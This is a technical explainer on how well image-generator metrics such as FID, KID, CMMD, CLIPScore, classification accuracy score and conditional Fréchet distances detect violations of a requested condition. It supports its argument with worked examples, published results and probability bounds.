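One objection is that real data look nothing like these toy distributions. Räisä and colleagues respond that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That seems a fair warning, but the checks can't show how often the metrics fail on real images. The researchers conclude that none of the metrics can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another.

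### Retraining changes FID

Two generators trained with the same recipe can have different FIDs by chance. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred SiT networks on ImageNet to measure these differences. In the main experiment, they trained the same model 25 times with different random seeds and generated ten sets of images from each copy. The average FID was 34.74, but individual results ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

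Most of that spread came from training. FID had a standard deviation of 0.44 across retrained models and 0.14 across sets of images from one model. Researchers who report error bars usually get them by resampling from one model, so they miss the larger source of variation. The random noise that the training procedure adds to images contributed most, followed by the network's random starting weights and the order of the training images. When Dufour and colleagues fixed all three and retrained the model 24 times, the standard deviation fell to 0.05.

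The problem persisted with larger models and longer training. Across four model sizes and training runs of up to two million steps, the standard deviation stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.3%. Choosing the best guidance scale separately for each model and sampling seed roughly halved the relative spread, from 1.26% to 0.67%, but also changed which copies ranked best.

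Dufour and colleagues recommend treating FID gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive, but elsewhere in the paper they set the limit at 2%, and at 3–4% for claims without repeated training runs. The 3–4% limit makes the most sense for comparing one run of each method. If the FID of single runs has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8%. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by more than 1.3% nearly half the time, and by more than 3.6% about one time in 20.

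By this standard, some published rankings mean little. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet generators, for example, RAE-XL and REPA-E have FIDs of 1.16 and 1.17, a gap of less than 1%. Dufour and colleagues studied only one family of models on one dataset, so the right threshold for other generators could be higher or lower. Still, a generator that returns one unsafe picture in 1,000 could easily have a better FID than a retrained copy that returns none.

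### The choice of features

Inception-v3 learned to classify objects from about a million photographs, most showing one main object. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that this training makes a network ignore differences in texture and sharpness, because they don't change what an object is. People notice those differences, so a picture can look worse without its features changing much.

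Jayasumana and colleagues found a clear case of this in 2024. They compared the text-to-image model Muse with a version of it that stopped refining its pictures early. Raters preferred the full model's picture in 92.5% of comparisons and the shortened version's in 6.9%. But the full model had a worse FID (21.40 against 18.42) and a worse KID. Only CMMD ranked the full model higher, as the raters did. The FIDs were calculated on pictures generated from COCO captions, while the raters saw pictures generated from a different set of prompts, but that seems unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

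In another test, they converted the full model's pictures into grids of codes, gave each code a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one, and converted the grids back into pictures. The damage was easy to see, yet FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD correctly got worse.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared 17 metrics with human judgements in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. People found images from the best diffusion models more realistic than FID and the other common metrics suggested. The researchers recommended replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels.

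Developers can optimise for any fixed set of features, so switching to a newer network doesn't remove the problem. Yang and colleagues therefore average over six networks. For each one, they divide the generator's Fréchet distance by that of real validation photographs, so the validation photographs score 1. When they retrained a generator called JiT-B to minimise ordinary FID in a single sampling step, its FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but its six-network average got worse, from 15.65 to 22.48. Their best generator at 256 × 256 pixels had an average of 1.89, so its images were still further from the training photographs than the validation photographs were. They say the average should not replace human evaluation.

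Medical images are a harder test, because developers often want them for training other models. Wu and colleagues generated retinal images and added them to the training data of networks that detect glaucoma or outline layers of the retina. They tested 24 versions of three generators with seven metrics, including FID, KID and CMMD. The metrics mostly ranked the versions the same way, but the rankings didn't match how useful the images were as training data.

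As the FID of the study's GAN fell from 176 to 17, its pictures tended to become less useful for training glaucoma detectors. The rank correlation between FID and usefulness was 0.69, whereas an ideal metric would give −1. The two diffusion models showed no significant relationship. Using RETFound, a network trained on retinal images, as the feature extractor made little difference. FID is unreliable on test sets as small as these, which had 654 and 50 real images, but CMMD, which is more reliable on small samples, did no better. Wu and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety or a shortage of difficult cases might explain the result, but they didn't establish the cause.

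### What FID is still good for

FID is still useful for finding large differences between two sets of images, especially missing categories. When Chen removed two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, FID detected the change in 93% of trials with 200 images per set, more often than any of the seven other methods tested. With half the classes missing from a 200-class dataset, FID detected the change in 94% of trials. FID also rose steadily, from 6.0 to 57.9, as Chen made a face generator's output less varied.

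FID also works reasonably well for tracking progress within one project, if the developers keep the reference set, image processing and number of images the same and train each version several times. Published FIDs go back almost a decade, so researchers can roughly compare a new generator with older ones. The comparison is more convincing when a second feature extractor or human ratings give a similar result.

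FID does not measure whether images have a requested property, so researchers need a separate check for that. Wu and colleagues wanted every generated photograph of a retina to show glaucoma, and they trained classifiers to detect it. The classifiers detected glaucoma in 93.2% of the GAN's images and 94.1% of those from one of the diffusion models.

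## Do the conditional versions check that the condition was obeyed?

Researchers have adapted IS and FID to use the requested condition, and have added other scores that compare images with labels or prompts. Unlike plain IS and FID, these scores can be used to detect a generator that ignores its condition. But they don't count violations, and most of them can be good even when the generator often violates its condition.

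### Splitting the Inception Score by class

Benny and colleagues split IS into a between-class score (BCIS) and a within-class score (WCIS). The evaluator groups the generated images by requested class c and averages the classifier's predictions within each group to get p(y | c). Then

BCIS = exp{E[KL(p(y | c) ‖ p(y))]},

WCIS = exp{E[KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | c))]},

IS = BCIS × WCIS,

where E is an average over the requested classes for BCIS, and over the images and their requested classes for WCIS. BCIS is high when different requests lead to different predictions, so higher is better. WCIS is high when a single request leads to many different predictions, so lower is better. The product formula holds because an image's average divergence from the overall mix of classes equals its average divergence from the mix for its own request, plus that mix's average divergence from the overall one. The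 exponential turns this sum into a product.

In the earlier example of a generator with the conditions "safe" and "unsafe", suppose both are requested equally often and the classifier is always right. If the generator obeys every request, IS and BCIS are both 2 and WCIS is 1. If it ignores the requests and returns safe or unsafe pictures at random, IS is still 2, but BCIS falls to 1 and WCIS rises to 2, so splitting the score reveals the failure.

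The conditional Inception Score doesn't detect a generator that consistently swaps safe and unsafe pictures. Such a generator has a between-class score (BCIS) of 2 and a within-class score (WCIS) of 1, the same as a generator that produces what was requested. The scores depend on whether the two requests lead to different predictions, but not on whether those predictions match the requests.

Rare violations have little effect on BCIS. If one "safe" request in 1,000 returns an unsafe picture, BCIS drops from 2 to about 1.992. IS drops far less, to 1.999999, but an evaluator would still struggle to attribute the drop in BCIS to violations. Benny and colleagues measured a BCIS of only 9.52 out of a possible 10 even for real digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes.

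### Splitting FID by class

The FID version has a between-class part (BCFID) and a within-class part (WCFID). For BCFID, the evaluator replaces each class with its average feature vector and applies the FID formula to those averages. For WCFID, which other researchers call intra-FID, the evaluator computes a separate FID for each class and takes the mean:

BCFID = ‖μ_R − μ_G‖² + Tr(B_R + B_G − 2(B_R B_G)^½),

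WCFID = E[FID(real images of class c, images generated for class c)],

FID ≤ BCFID + WCFID.

R stands for real and G for generated. B_R and B_G are the covariance matrices of the class averages. Benny and colleagues prove the inequality and suggest using the sum on its right-hand side as a single score for conditional generation.

The inequality holds even without BCFID, because WCFID alone is never smaller than FID. FID measures the smallest change that turns one overall mean and covariance into the other. WCFID measures the change needed when every image must stay in its own class, which can't be smaller. For the same reason, WCFID is never smaller than BCFID, so if WCFID is zero, all three distances are zero.

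WCFID also detects the consistent swap, but BCFID doesn't when the two classes are equally common. The swapped generator has the same two class averages as the real data, but with the labels swapped, and BCFID doesn't use the labels to match generated averages to real ones.

### A generator with a good FID and the wrong classes

To test the split, Benny and colleagues took real MNIST digits and shuffled the labels of a growing share of them, from none to all. IS and FID stayed flat because the images never changed. BCIS fell immediately, WCIS rose correspondingly, and both WCFID and BCFID increased.

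They found a similar failure in trained generators. On CIFAR-10 they compared several GANs, including CGAN, which gives the label to both the generator and the discriminator, and SGAN, which they modified so that its generator accepts a label. They also tested InfoGAN, which finds categories in unlabelled images that the evaluator must then match to the real classes. Twenty participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each generator's images matched their classes.

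| | CGAN | InfoGAN | SGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 4.31 | 5.17 | 4.46 |
| IS (higher is better) | 7.10 | 6.52 | 6.84 |
| WCFID (lower is better) | 7.14 | 14.59 | 17.07 |
| BCFID (lower is better) | 6.30 | 10.13 | 12.34 |
| WCIS (lower is better) | 1.22 | 2.01 | 2.52 |
| BCIS (higher is better) | 5.78 | 3.25 | 2.71 |
| Classifier accuracy | 69.51% | 65.69% | 11.27% |
| Participants' class rating | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

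SGAN's FID and IS are both within 4% of CGAN's, but a classifier assigned only 11.27% of SGAN's images to the requested class, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Comparing the two generators by FID and IS alone would therefore miss that SGAN barely responds to its labels.

The FIDs in this table aren't comparable with FIDs published elsewhere. Benny and colleagues used features from a different classifier, VGG-16, and computed FID on ten randomly chosen features at a time. They averaged the results of 100 such draws and divided by the number of features.

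SGAN's failure is as clear in the accuracy row as in the new scores. Accuracy is also the simplest measure of obedience, because it equals one minus the violation rate when the property is "shows the requested class" and the classifier is the checker. Benny and colleagues object that an image can pass while looking unrealistic, since the correct class only has to be slightly more probable than the others. InfoGAN's results support their point, because its accuracy was close to CGAN's but participants gave it a much lower class rating.

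That is a good reason to report other scores alongside accuracy, but it doesn't make them better estimates of the violation rate. The more serious problem with accuracy is that the classifier itself makes errors. It labelled 85.2% of real CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, so even a perfect generator would appear to have a violation rate of nearly 15%.

### Two rings with an FID of zero

FID and accuracy can both be perfect when every class is wrong. Suppose images have only two features and each class forms a ring around the origin. In the real data, class 1 has radius 1 and class 2 has radius 3. A generator produces rings with radii √3 (about 1.73) and √7 (about 2.65) instead. A ring of radius r has a variance of r²/2 along each axis, which gives:

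| Variance along each axis | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Class 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Both classes together | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The overall means and covariances match, so FID is zero. A circle of radius 2.2 separates the classes in both collections, so the classification error is zero too. But class 1 has an FID of 2(√0.5 − √1.5)² ≈ 0.54 and class 2 has an FID of 2(√4.5 − √3.5)² ≈ 0.13. WCFID is their average, about 0.33. BCFID is zero, because every ring is centred on the origin. If the condition for class 2 were "radius exactly 3", every output the generator produced for that class would violate it.

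Benny and colleagues introduced this kind of example with generated radii of 1.5 and 2.5, which give an overall variance of 2.125 instead of 2.5. FID would therefore be about 0.03, not zero as they state. BCFID is zero for their radii too, although they say it is above zero.

### Weak classes and small samples

WCFID is an average over classes, so it can hide a class that the generator handles badly. If 999 classes have an FID of 5 and one has an FID of 100, WCFID is 5.095, only 1.9% higher than if every class had an FID of 5. Retraining the same model can easily change ordinary FID by that much. Weighting classes by how often they occur hides failures in rare classes even more.

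An evaluator can list each class's FID instead of averaging them. When Benny and colleagues did this for BigGAN, they found large differences between classes. Images from the worst classes didn't resemble the real ones, and in a few classes, such as "digital clock", the generator had collapsed onto a few images. Per-class accuracy gave a different ranking. "Notebook" and "monitor" had some of the lowest accuracies because the classifier confused the two, but their images looked better than those from the classes with the worst FIDs.

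Sample size limits these per-class figures. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs per class, enough to cover at most 49 of the 2,048 feature directions. Benny and colleagues found the results very unstable. As a compromise, they computed FID on 50 randomly drawn features and averaged the scores over 100 draws. About 94% of feature pairs never appear in the same draw, so their correlations don't affect the score.

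The compromise doesn't remove sampling error either. When Benny and colleagues compared real training photographs with real validation photographs, FID was 0.11 but WCFID was 4.15. Both collections are real, so most of that 4.15 is probably sampling error. KID avoids FID's systematic error, but Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) note in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* that its random error is too large even with the roughly 1,000 training photographs ImageNet has for each class.

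Text prompts make the problem worse because a reference set often has only one image per prompt, which is too few to estimate a covariance.

### Comparing image–condition pairs

DeVries and colleagues avoid separate calculations for each condition. Their Fréchet Joint Distance (FJD) attaches the condition to the image and applies the FID formula to the combined vector

z = [f(x), α h(c)].

Here f(x) is the vector of image features, h(c) is a vector that encodes the condition, and α is a weight. For class labels, h(c) is a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the requested class. Bounding boxes, captions and other kinds of condition need their own encoders. When α = 0, FJD equals FID. DeVries and colleagues recommend setting α to the average length of the image feature vectors divided by that of the condition vectors, so that both parts count about equally.

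The covariance matrix of the combined vectors includes the covariances between image features and conditions, which reveal a swap. Suppose a single feature is +1 for safe pictures and −1 for unsafe ones, and the evaluator codes the two requests as +1 and −1. Feature and request always have the same sign in the real data, but always have opposite signs if the generator swaps them. FID is still zero, but FJD is 4α² when the condition's weight α is at most 1, and 4 when α is larger.

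DeVries and colleagues tested FJD on simple drawings of shapes with known positions, sizes and orientations. For 30% of the samples, they swapped conditions between pairs of drawings that differed in only one attribute, such as horizontal position. FID didn't change. FJD rose with the size of the mismatch when the condition was a bounding box, but it didn't change when the condition was a class label, because the label specified only the shape. FJD therefore can't detect violations of a requirement that its condition encoder leaves out.

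On ImageNet, FJD ranked three GANs in the same order as FID. The difference between the two scores was more informative, since it was smaller for generators that obeyed the condition more often. It was 23.9, 14.3 and 7.5 for generators with accuracies of 18.2%, 35.7% and 67.4%, respectively, although three generators are too few to establish a general rule.

Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance*, compare the distributions of images under each condition, then average over conditions. Benny and colleagues use the abbreviation CFID for their BCFID and WCFID pair, but the conditional FID of Soloveitchik and colleagues is a different metric:

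conditional FID = ‖m − m̂‖² + Tr[(C − Ĉ) V⁻¹ (C − Ĉ)ᵀ] + Tr[S + Ŝ − 2(S^½ Ŝ S^½)^½].

The hats mark generated images. The vector m is the mean of the image features, V is the covariance matrix of the condition features, and C holds the covariances between image features and condition features. S is the variation in image features that remains after the best linear prediction from the condition. The middle term grows when real and generated images depend differently on the condition. In the swap example it is (1 − (−1))²/1 = 4, the same as FJD with a large weight. This agrees with a general proof by Soloveitchik and colleagues that the distance between the distributions of pairs approaches the average distance under each condition as the weight on the condition grows.

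One comparison tested two image-to-image generators on photographs of faces. PIX2PIX was trained on matched pairs of input and output, and MUNIT on two unmatched collections. MUNIT's faces looked slightly better but had nothing to do with its inputs. MUNIT scored better on FID, where lower is better, with 37.02 against 41.23 for PIX2PIX. PIX2PIX scored better on conditional FID, with 62.39 against 91.82.

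Conditional FID also penalises a lack of variety. One version of a generator that coloured sketches of shoes varied its output, while another made every shoe black and red. The uniform version did better on PSNR, which measures pixel-by-pixel similarity to the original photograph, but had a worse conditional FID (45.81, against 26.57).

Conditional FID and FID typically behaved alike when all the generators being compared had trained on matched pairs, presumably because those generators all followed their inputs closely and differed mainly in image quality. Conditional FID needs more samples than FID to reach a stable value.

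### Only linear links count

FJD and conditional FID both use covariances, which measure only linear relationships. Suppose users set a dial to −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and real pictures are bright at −1 and 1 but dark at 0. If brightness is 1 for bright pictures and 0 for dark ones, its covariance with the dial is zero, because brightness doesn't rise or fall steadily as the dial turns.

A generator that ignores the dial and makes a bright picture two times in three has the same average brightness and variance, and the same zero covariance with the dial, so both distances are zero. But it breaks the condition in 4/9 of cases, or about 44%.

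A one-hot code for the three dial settings would fix this example, since it gives each setting its own average. It wouldn't fix the two-rings example, where all the class averages are equal and the covariance between features and label is therefore zero in both collections. As a result, FJD and conditional FID are zero, while WCFID is 0.33. The formula for conditional FID assumes that the variation around the average is the same under every condition, which is false for two rings of different sizes. Soloveitchik and colleagues mention allowing this variation to differ between conditions as future work.

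No encoding can give every possible text prompt its own average. Whether the distance responds to a requirement depends on how the text encoder represents that requirement. A requirement that takes effect only in combination with another word may have no linear relationship to the image.

### Scores for text prompts

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) applies the same conditional formula to text-to-image generators. Its metric, cFreD, uses image features from DINOv2 and prompt features from a CLIP text encoder. A later paper, *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Frechet Distance*, extends cFreD to video.

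Koo and colleagues tested whether cFreD ranks generators as people do. They used two existing sets of human preferences, HPDv2 and PartiPrompts, and ratings of newer generators from a public leaderboard. They scored the newer generators on 1,000 captions from COCO. The table gives the number of pairs each metric ordered as people did and its squared correlation with human preference.

| | Compared | Pairs ordered as people did: cFreD | FID | Squared correlation: cFreD | FID |
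|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 9 generators and real photographs | 41 of 45 | 39 of 45 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| PartiPrompts | 4 generators | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| COCO captions | 9 newer generators | 24 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

On HPDv2, cFreD ordered only two more pairs correctly than FID did, despite the correlation of 0.97. On PartiPrompts, the two metrics gave the same ranking. Both tests were also somewhat circular, because Koo and colleagues used the picture people liked best for each prompt as the reference image, so popular generators supplied much of the reference set.

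The COCO test used real photographs as references and is more convincing. FID did worse than chance, while cFreD got two thirds of the pairs right. ImageReward, which was trained on human preferences, got 29 of 36 right. The sample was also small for this kind of metric, because 1,000 images can't determine the covariance matrix of DINOv2's 1,536 features.

Asking people which picture they prefer also doesn't check whether the condition was obeyed. They weigh beauty and realism as well as the match to the prompt, and may prefer an attractive picture that leaves out part of the request. The study shows that cFreD is probably better than FID for ranking text-to-image generators, but it doesn't estimate how often the generators break a specific requirement.

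CLIPScore is simpler and needs no reference images. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to judge captions, and researchers now use it in reverse, to judge whether pictures fit their prompts. CLIP turns the picture and the text into vectors v and t, and the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(t, v), 0),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. As *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes, the result always lies between 0 and 2.5. Hessel and colleagues rarely saw cosines above about 0.4, so most scores fall between 0 and 1. To score a whole generator, the evaluator averages over its pictures.

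CLIPScore rates one image at a time, so an evaluator could use it to check each image against a threshold, but the check would make many mistakes. Hessel and colleagues tested it on 32,000 images, each with a correct caption and a copy of that caption with one noun wrong, such as "motorcycle" in place of "bicycle". CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score in 87.2% of cases. A threshold would probably be less accurate, because it would have to work across different images and prompts, while this test compared two captions of the same image.

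Captions also mostly describe what a picture contains, so CLIP was trained on few examples of requirements such as "no people". Averaging hides rare failures here too. If 999 pictures score 0.8 and one violation scores 0.3, the average is 0.7995.

CLIPScore ranked generators very poorly on HPDv2. Koo and colleagues found that it put the real photographs last and gave the highest score to the generator that people liked least. Some researchers report FID and CLIPScore together to cover both quality and obedience to the condition. Koo and colleagues tried a weighted sum of the two, with weights fitted to the COCO results. The sum ordered 60% of pairs correctly on COCO but only 30% on HPDv2.

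### Training a classifier on generated images

To compute Ravuri and Vinyals's Classification Accuracy Score (CAS), the evaluator trains a classifier on generated images instead of real photographs, labelling each image with the class requested from the generator. CAS is that classifier's accuracy on real photographs. If the generator swapped "safe" and "unsafe", the classifier would learn the labels the wrong way round and score close to 0%.

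On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, CAS and FID ranked two generators in opposite orders. BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN with more layers, had an FID of 11.78. VQ-VAE-2, which compresses images into codes and learns to generate new codes, had a much worse FID of 38.05. But a classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images reached 54.83% accuracy, compared with 42.65% for BigGAN-deep's images and 73.09% for real photographs. A plausible reason is that BigGAN-deep's images varied too little within each class.

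Ravuri and Vinyals also found that FID penalises some images that look almost the same as the originals. When they compressed real photographs with VQ-VAE-2 and decoded them, the reconstructions had an FID of 8.69, worse than BigGAN-deep's 7.42 at a different setting. Training on the reconstructions lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points.

CAS gives a result for every class, which exposed previously unreported failures. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images classified none of the real images of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas correctly. The main drawback is that each generator needs a newly trained classifier, which in 2019 took about 10 hours and cost about $15 on rented hardware. Benny and colleagues add that different generators may suit different training settings, which could bias the comparison.

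A generator can have a high CAS and still violate the condition often. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the generator returns the requested class 70% of the time and one of the other nine at random otherwise. About 70% of its lynx pictures are labeled "lynx", and about 3% have each of the other labels. With enough realistic images, a good classifier would still learn to label them as lynxes. The generator's CAS could be as high as that of real data, even though its violation rate is 30%.

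Ravuri and Vinyals give a starker example, in which a generator sometimes returns a realistic image of the requested class and otherwise returns noise that looks nothing like a photograph. The noise doesn't affect how an ideal classifier labels real photographs, so CAS can match the score for real data no matter how often the noise appears. The same would hold if the generator returned unsafe pictures instead of noise, provided the test photographs contained nothing like them.

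## What would a perfect score prove about violations?

A generator can have an FID of zero and still violate its condition every time, as the two-ring example showed. For many properties, though, matching the reference set's mean and covariance limits the violation rate, and the limit has an exact formula. To ignore sampling error for now, suppose the evaluator has unlimited outputs and knows the FID exactly.

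### The highest violation rate at an FID of zero

Suppose that a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set, and that an output violates the property when this feature is 3 or more. If a generator's FID is zero, the feature has the same mean and standard deviation in its outputs. *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequalities* (Marshall and Olkin, 1960) gives a bound of 1/(1 + d²) on the probability that a variable is at least d standard deviations above its mean. Here d is 3, so at most 10% of outputs can violate the property.

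The proof uses a parabola,

q(x) = [(1 + dx)/(1 + d²)]².

It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever x is d or more, so the violation rate can't exceed the average of q. That average depends only on the mean (0) and the variance (1):

E[q(x)] = (1 + 2d·0 + d²·1)/(1 + d²)² = 1/(1 + d²).

A generator can reach this limit. Suppose the feature is 3 in 10% of outputs and −1/3 in the other 90%. Its mean is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 and its variance is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so FID is zero and the violation rate is 10%. If the feature were normally distributed in the reference set, only 0.13% of the reference examples would reach 3. If the feature were −1 in half of the reference examples and +1 in the other half, none would reach 3. The generator would then also have a perfect constraint-conditional FID, which is FID computed only against examples that satisfy the constraint, even though 10% of its outputs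 violate the constraint.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) prove the same limit for any number of features if the violating outputs form a closed convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A linear classifier creates such a region because it flags an output when a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold. Here, d is the distance from the mean to the nearest point of the region. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) gives the same formula and specifies the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features.

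| Distance d of the violation region | Highest violation rate at an FID of zero | Rate if the features follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 0.00003% |
| 10 | 1.0% | practically zero |

(The last column is for a region on one side of a single threshold.)

The limit falls slowly with distance from the mean, so guaranteeing a violation rate below 0.1% would require the region to be about 32 standard deviations away. If the region contains the mean, the violation rate could be close to 100%, because nearly all outputs can be at the mean while a tiny share lies far enough away to produce the right variance.

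The limit on the violation rate depends on the shape of the violation region. If an output violates the property when the feature is above 3 or below −3, Chebyshev's inequality limits the rate to 1/d², or 11.1% for d = 3. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, study the best possible limits for arbitrary regions, given any collection of averages such as means and covariances.

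When FID is above zero, the limit on violations is looser. For any one feature, FID is at least the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature is 3 in half the outputs and −1 in the other half. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2, each 1 away from its reference value, so FID is 1² + 1² = 2. Half the outputs violate the property, which is the most that an FID of 2 allows in this example. An FID of 2 would be good for an ImageNet generator, but Inception features don't have a standard deviation of 1, so the example's numbers don't apply directly.

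The conditional scores don't remove the problem. Even if the within-class FID is zero, the limit for each class is still 1/(1 + d²).

### How realistic are the worst cases?

A generator whose feature takes only two values is unusual. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) reports this as a standard criticism of Chebyshev's inequality, since only "pathological" distributions reach the limit. One remedy, dating to Gauss in 1821, is to assume that the distribution has a single peak. This multiplies the two-sided limit by 4/9, so at three standard deviations it falls from 11.1% to 4.9%, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution.

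The assumption of a single peak is hard to justify here, because violating outputs might well form a second peak, and their values can vary. Suppose 95% of outputs follow a bell curve centred on −0.158 and 5% follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 0.725. The overall mean is still 0 and the variance is still 1, so FID is zero. About 2.5% of outputs reach 3, nearly 19 times as many as under a single bell curve with the same mean and variance.

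Chen's two-cluster features work similarly. In a test with 2,500 samples, Chen adjusted them to match the mean and covariance of the real sample. Their FID was 0.003, compared with 19.5 for a second sample of real features.

All these limits also assume that a violation changes the features. If two pictures have the same features but only one has the property, a generator could return the wrong one every time without affecting FID. Exact constraints are especially vulnerable. A slight change to one pixel breaks the rule "total brightness equals k" but hardly changes the output of a network trained to recognise objects. Even a perfect match between the two feature distributions would therefore not prove that the generated pictures satisfy the constraint.

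### A small FID doesn't show that two distributions are close

The two-value generator and the bell curve have an FID of zero, but they are far apart by other measures. In one dimension, matching values in order from lowest to highest turns one distribution into another with the least mean squared movement. For these two distributions, that minimum, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, is about 0.83.

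This is an example of a general inequality that Matthias Gelbrich proved in 1990:

FID ≤ W₂²,

where W₂ is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two feature distributions. As *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* explains, the two sides are equal if both distributions belong to the same elliptical family, as two bell curves do, but usually not otherwise. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) uses the same inequality to analyse image generators.

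Because of the inequality, a large FID that sampling error can't explain shows that the feature distributions are at least that far apart. They can still be arbitrarily far apart when FID is small, so for a certificate an evaluator would need a score that can't be small when the distributions differ a lot.

A large FID doesn't prove violations either. A generator that returned only black-and-white landscapes would have a very large FID against ordinary safe photographs, but none of its pictures would contain nudity.

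### Rare violations barely change FID

Developers often care about violation rates far below 10%. The figures in this part come from calculations with the FID formula, not from experiments.

Suppose a generator matches the reference set perfectly, except that a share ε of its outputs violate the property and have one feature shifted up by 5. In the reference set, the feature has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the others. The violations raise the feature's mean by 5ε and its variance by 25ε(1 − ε), so

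FID = 25ε² + [√(1 + 25ε(1 − ε)) − 1]².

FID is 0.00018 if 0.1% of outputs are violations and 0.016 if 1% are. For small ε, the expression in square brackets is about 12.5ε, so FID is about 181ε². Making violations ten times rarer therefore makes their effect on FID about 100 times smaller.

Dufour and colleagues treat a 1.3% gap in FID as inconclusive, which is a difference of 0.026 for an FID of 2. In this example, about 1.3% of outputs would have to be violations to raise FID by that much. At that rate, a service that handled a million requests a day would produce about 13,000 violations daily. Violations that look very different from other outputs are easier to detect. If they shifted the feature by 20 instead of 5, a violation rate of 0.1% would raise FID by 0.034.

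Violations can also improve FID. Suppose the generator's outputs are slightly too uniform, as they often are under strong guidance, so the feature has a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. Without violations, this feature adds 0.01 to FID. If 1% of outputs become violations, the standard deviation rises to 1.03, which is closer to 1, and the feature's contribution to FID falls to 0.0033.

FID is much more sensitive when the feature doesn't vary at all in the reference set. Suppose the feature is always k there, and the generator returns k + 5 in a share ε of outputs and k in the rest. FID then equals the average squared error, 25ε, which grows in proportion to the violation rate instead of its square.

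| Violation rate | FID contribution, matching spread | FID contribution, generator too uniform | FID contribution, no spread in the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.00018 | 0.0075 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 0.016 | 0.0033 | 0.25 |

A perfect FID proves that a constraint holds in only one case, when the feature has the same value k throughout the reference set. An FID of exactly zero then means that, with probability one, every generated output also has the value k. If the FID is above zero, the share of outputs that differ from k by r or more is still at most FID/r².

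This would apply to the photographs with standardised brightness if the evaluator used total brightness as a feature. But the earlier generator that always returns 100.01 instead of 100 would have an FID of only 0.0001. Adding up each picture's pixels would also be easier than computing FID.

Switching to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which KID and CMMD use, doesn't help with rare violations. If a share ε of outputs are violations from a different distribution and the rest match the reference set, MMD² is exactly ε² times its value for the violations alone. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is never more than 2, so a violation rate of 0.1% can't raise it above 0.000002. An MMD of exactly zero would rule out violations that show up in the features, but no evaluator can confirm an exact zero from a finite sample, and a small value is compatible with rare violations of any kind.

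### Total variation bounds every event but is hard to measure

Unlike FID, total variation distance bounds the violation rate, even if the reference set itself contains violations. If the generator's outputs are at a distance D from the reference distribution, then

generator's violation rate ≤ reference violation rate + D.

This holds for every property at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) applies the same fact to AI systems that write code. If a developer replaces one component, a bound on total variation also bounds the change in the probability of any final outcome, such as accepting a faulty program.

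D is hard to estimate. Two large collections of real photographs may have no identical pictures in common, even if both came from the same source. An evaluator who treated each collection as a complete distribution would then calculate a total variation distance of 1, the maximum.

Sorting the outputs into a manageable number of classes makes estimation possible. Priami shows how many samples are enough to estimate the distance between two distributions over m classes to within τ, with a probability of error of at most δ:

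N ≥ (m²/2τ²) ln(4m/δ).

For 1,000 classes, an accuracy of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 56 billion samples from each distribution. The formula is conservative, and a sharper analysis would probably reduce the number to around ten million. Even so, the bound covers only properties that depend on the class, and 1,000 classes describe a picture very coarsely.

With two classes, "has the property" and "lacks the property", the formula gives a sample size of about 100,000. Total variation is then the difference between the two violation rates, so the evaluator can just count the generator's violations and leave out the reference set.

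### Wasserstein distance needs a margin

As the brightness example showed, a small Wasserstein distance doesn't rule out small violations in every output. It does limit how many outputs violate the property by a lot. If every reference example has the property, any output that is at least r away from having it must move at least r to match one of them. The average squared movement is therefore at least r² times the share of such outputs, which gives

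share of outputs that miss by r or more ≤ W₂²/r².

For the generator that returns a brightness of 100 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 110 in the other, W₂² is 0.1. With a margin of 10, the bound is 0.1/100 = 0.001, which is the true rate. For the generator that always returns 100.01, W₂² is 0.0001. With a margin of 1, the bound shows that at most 0.01% of outputs are wrong by 1 or more. But with a margin of 0.01, the bound is 100%, so it can't rule out that every output breaks the exact rule.

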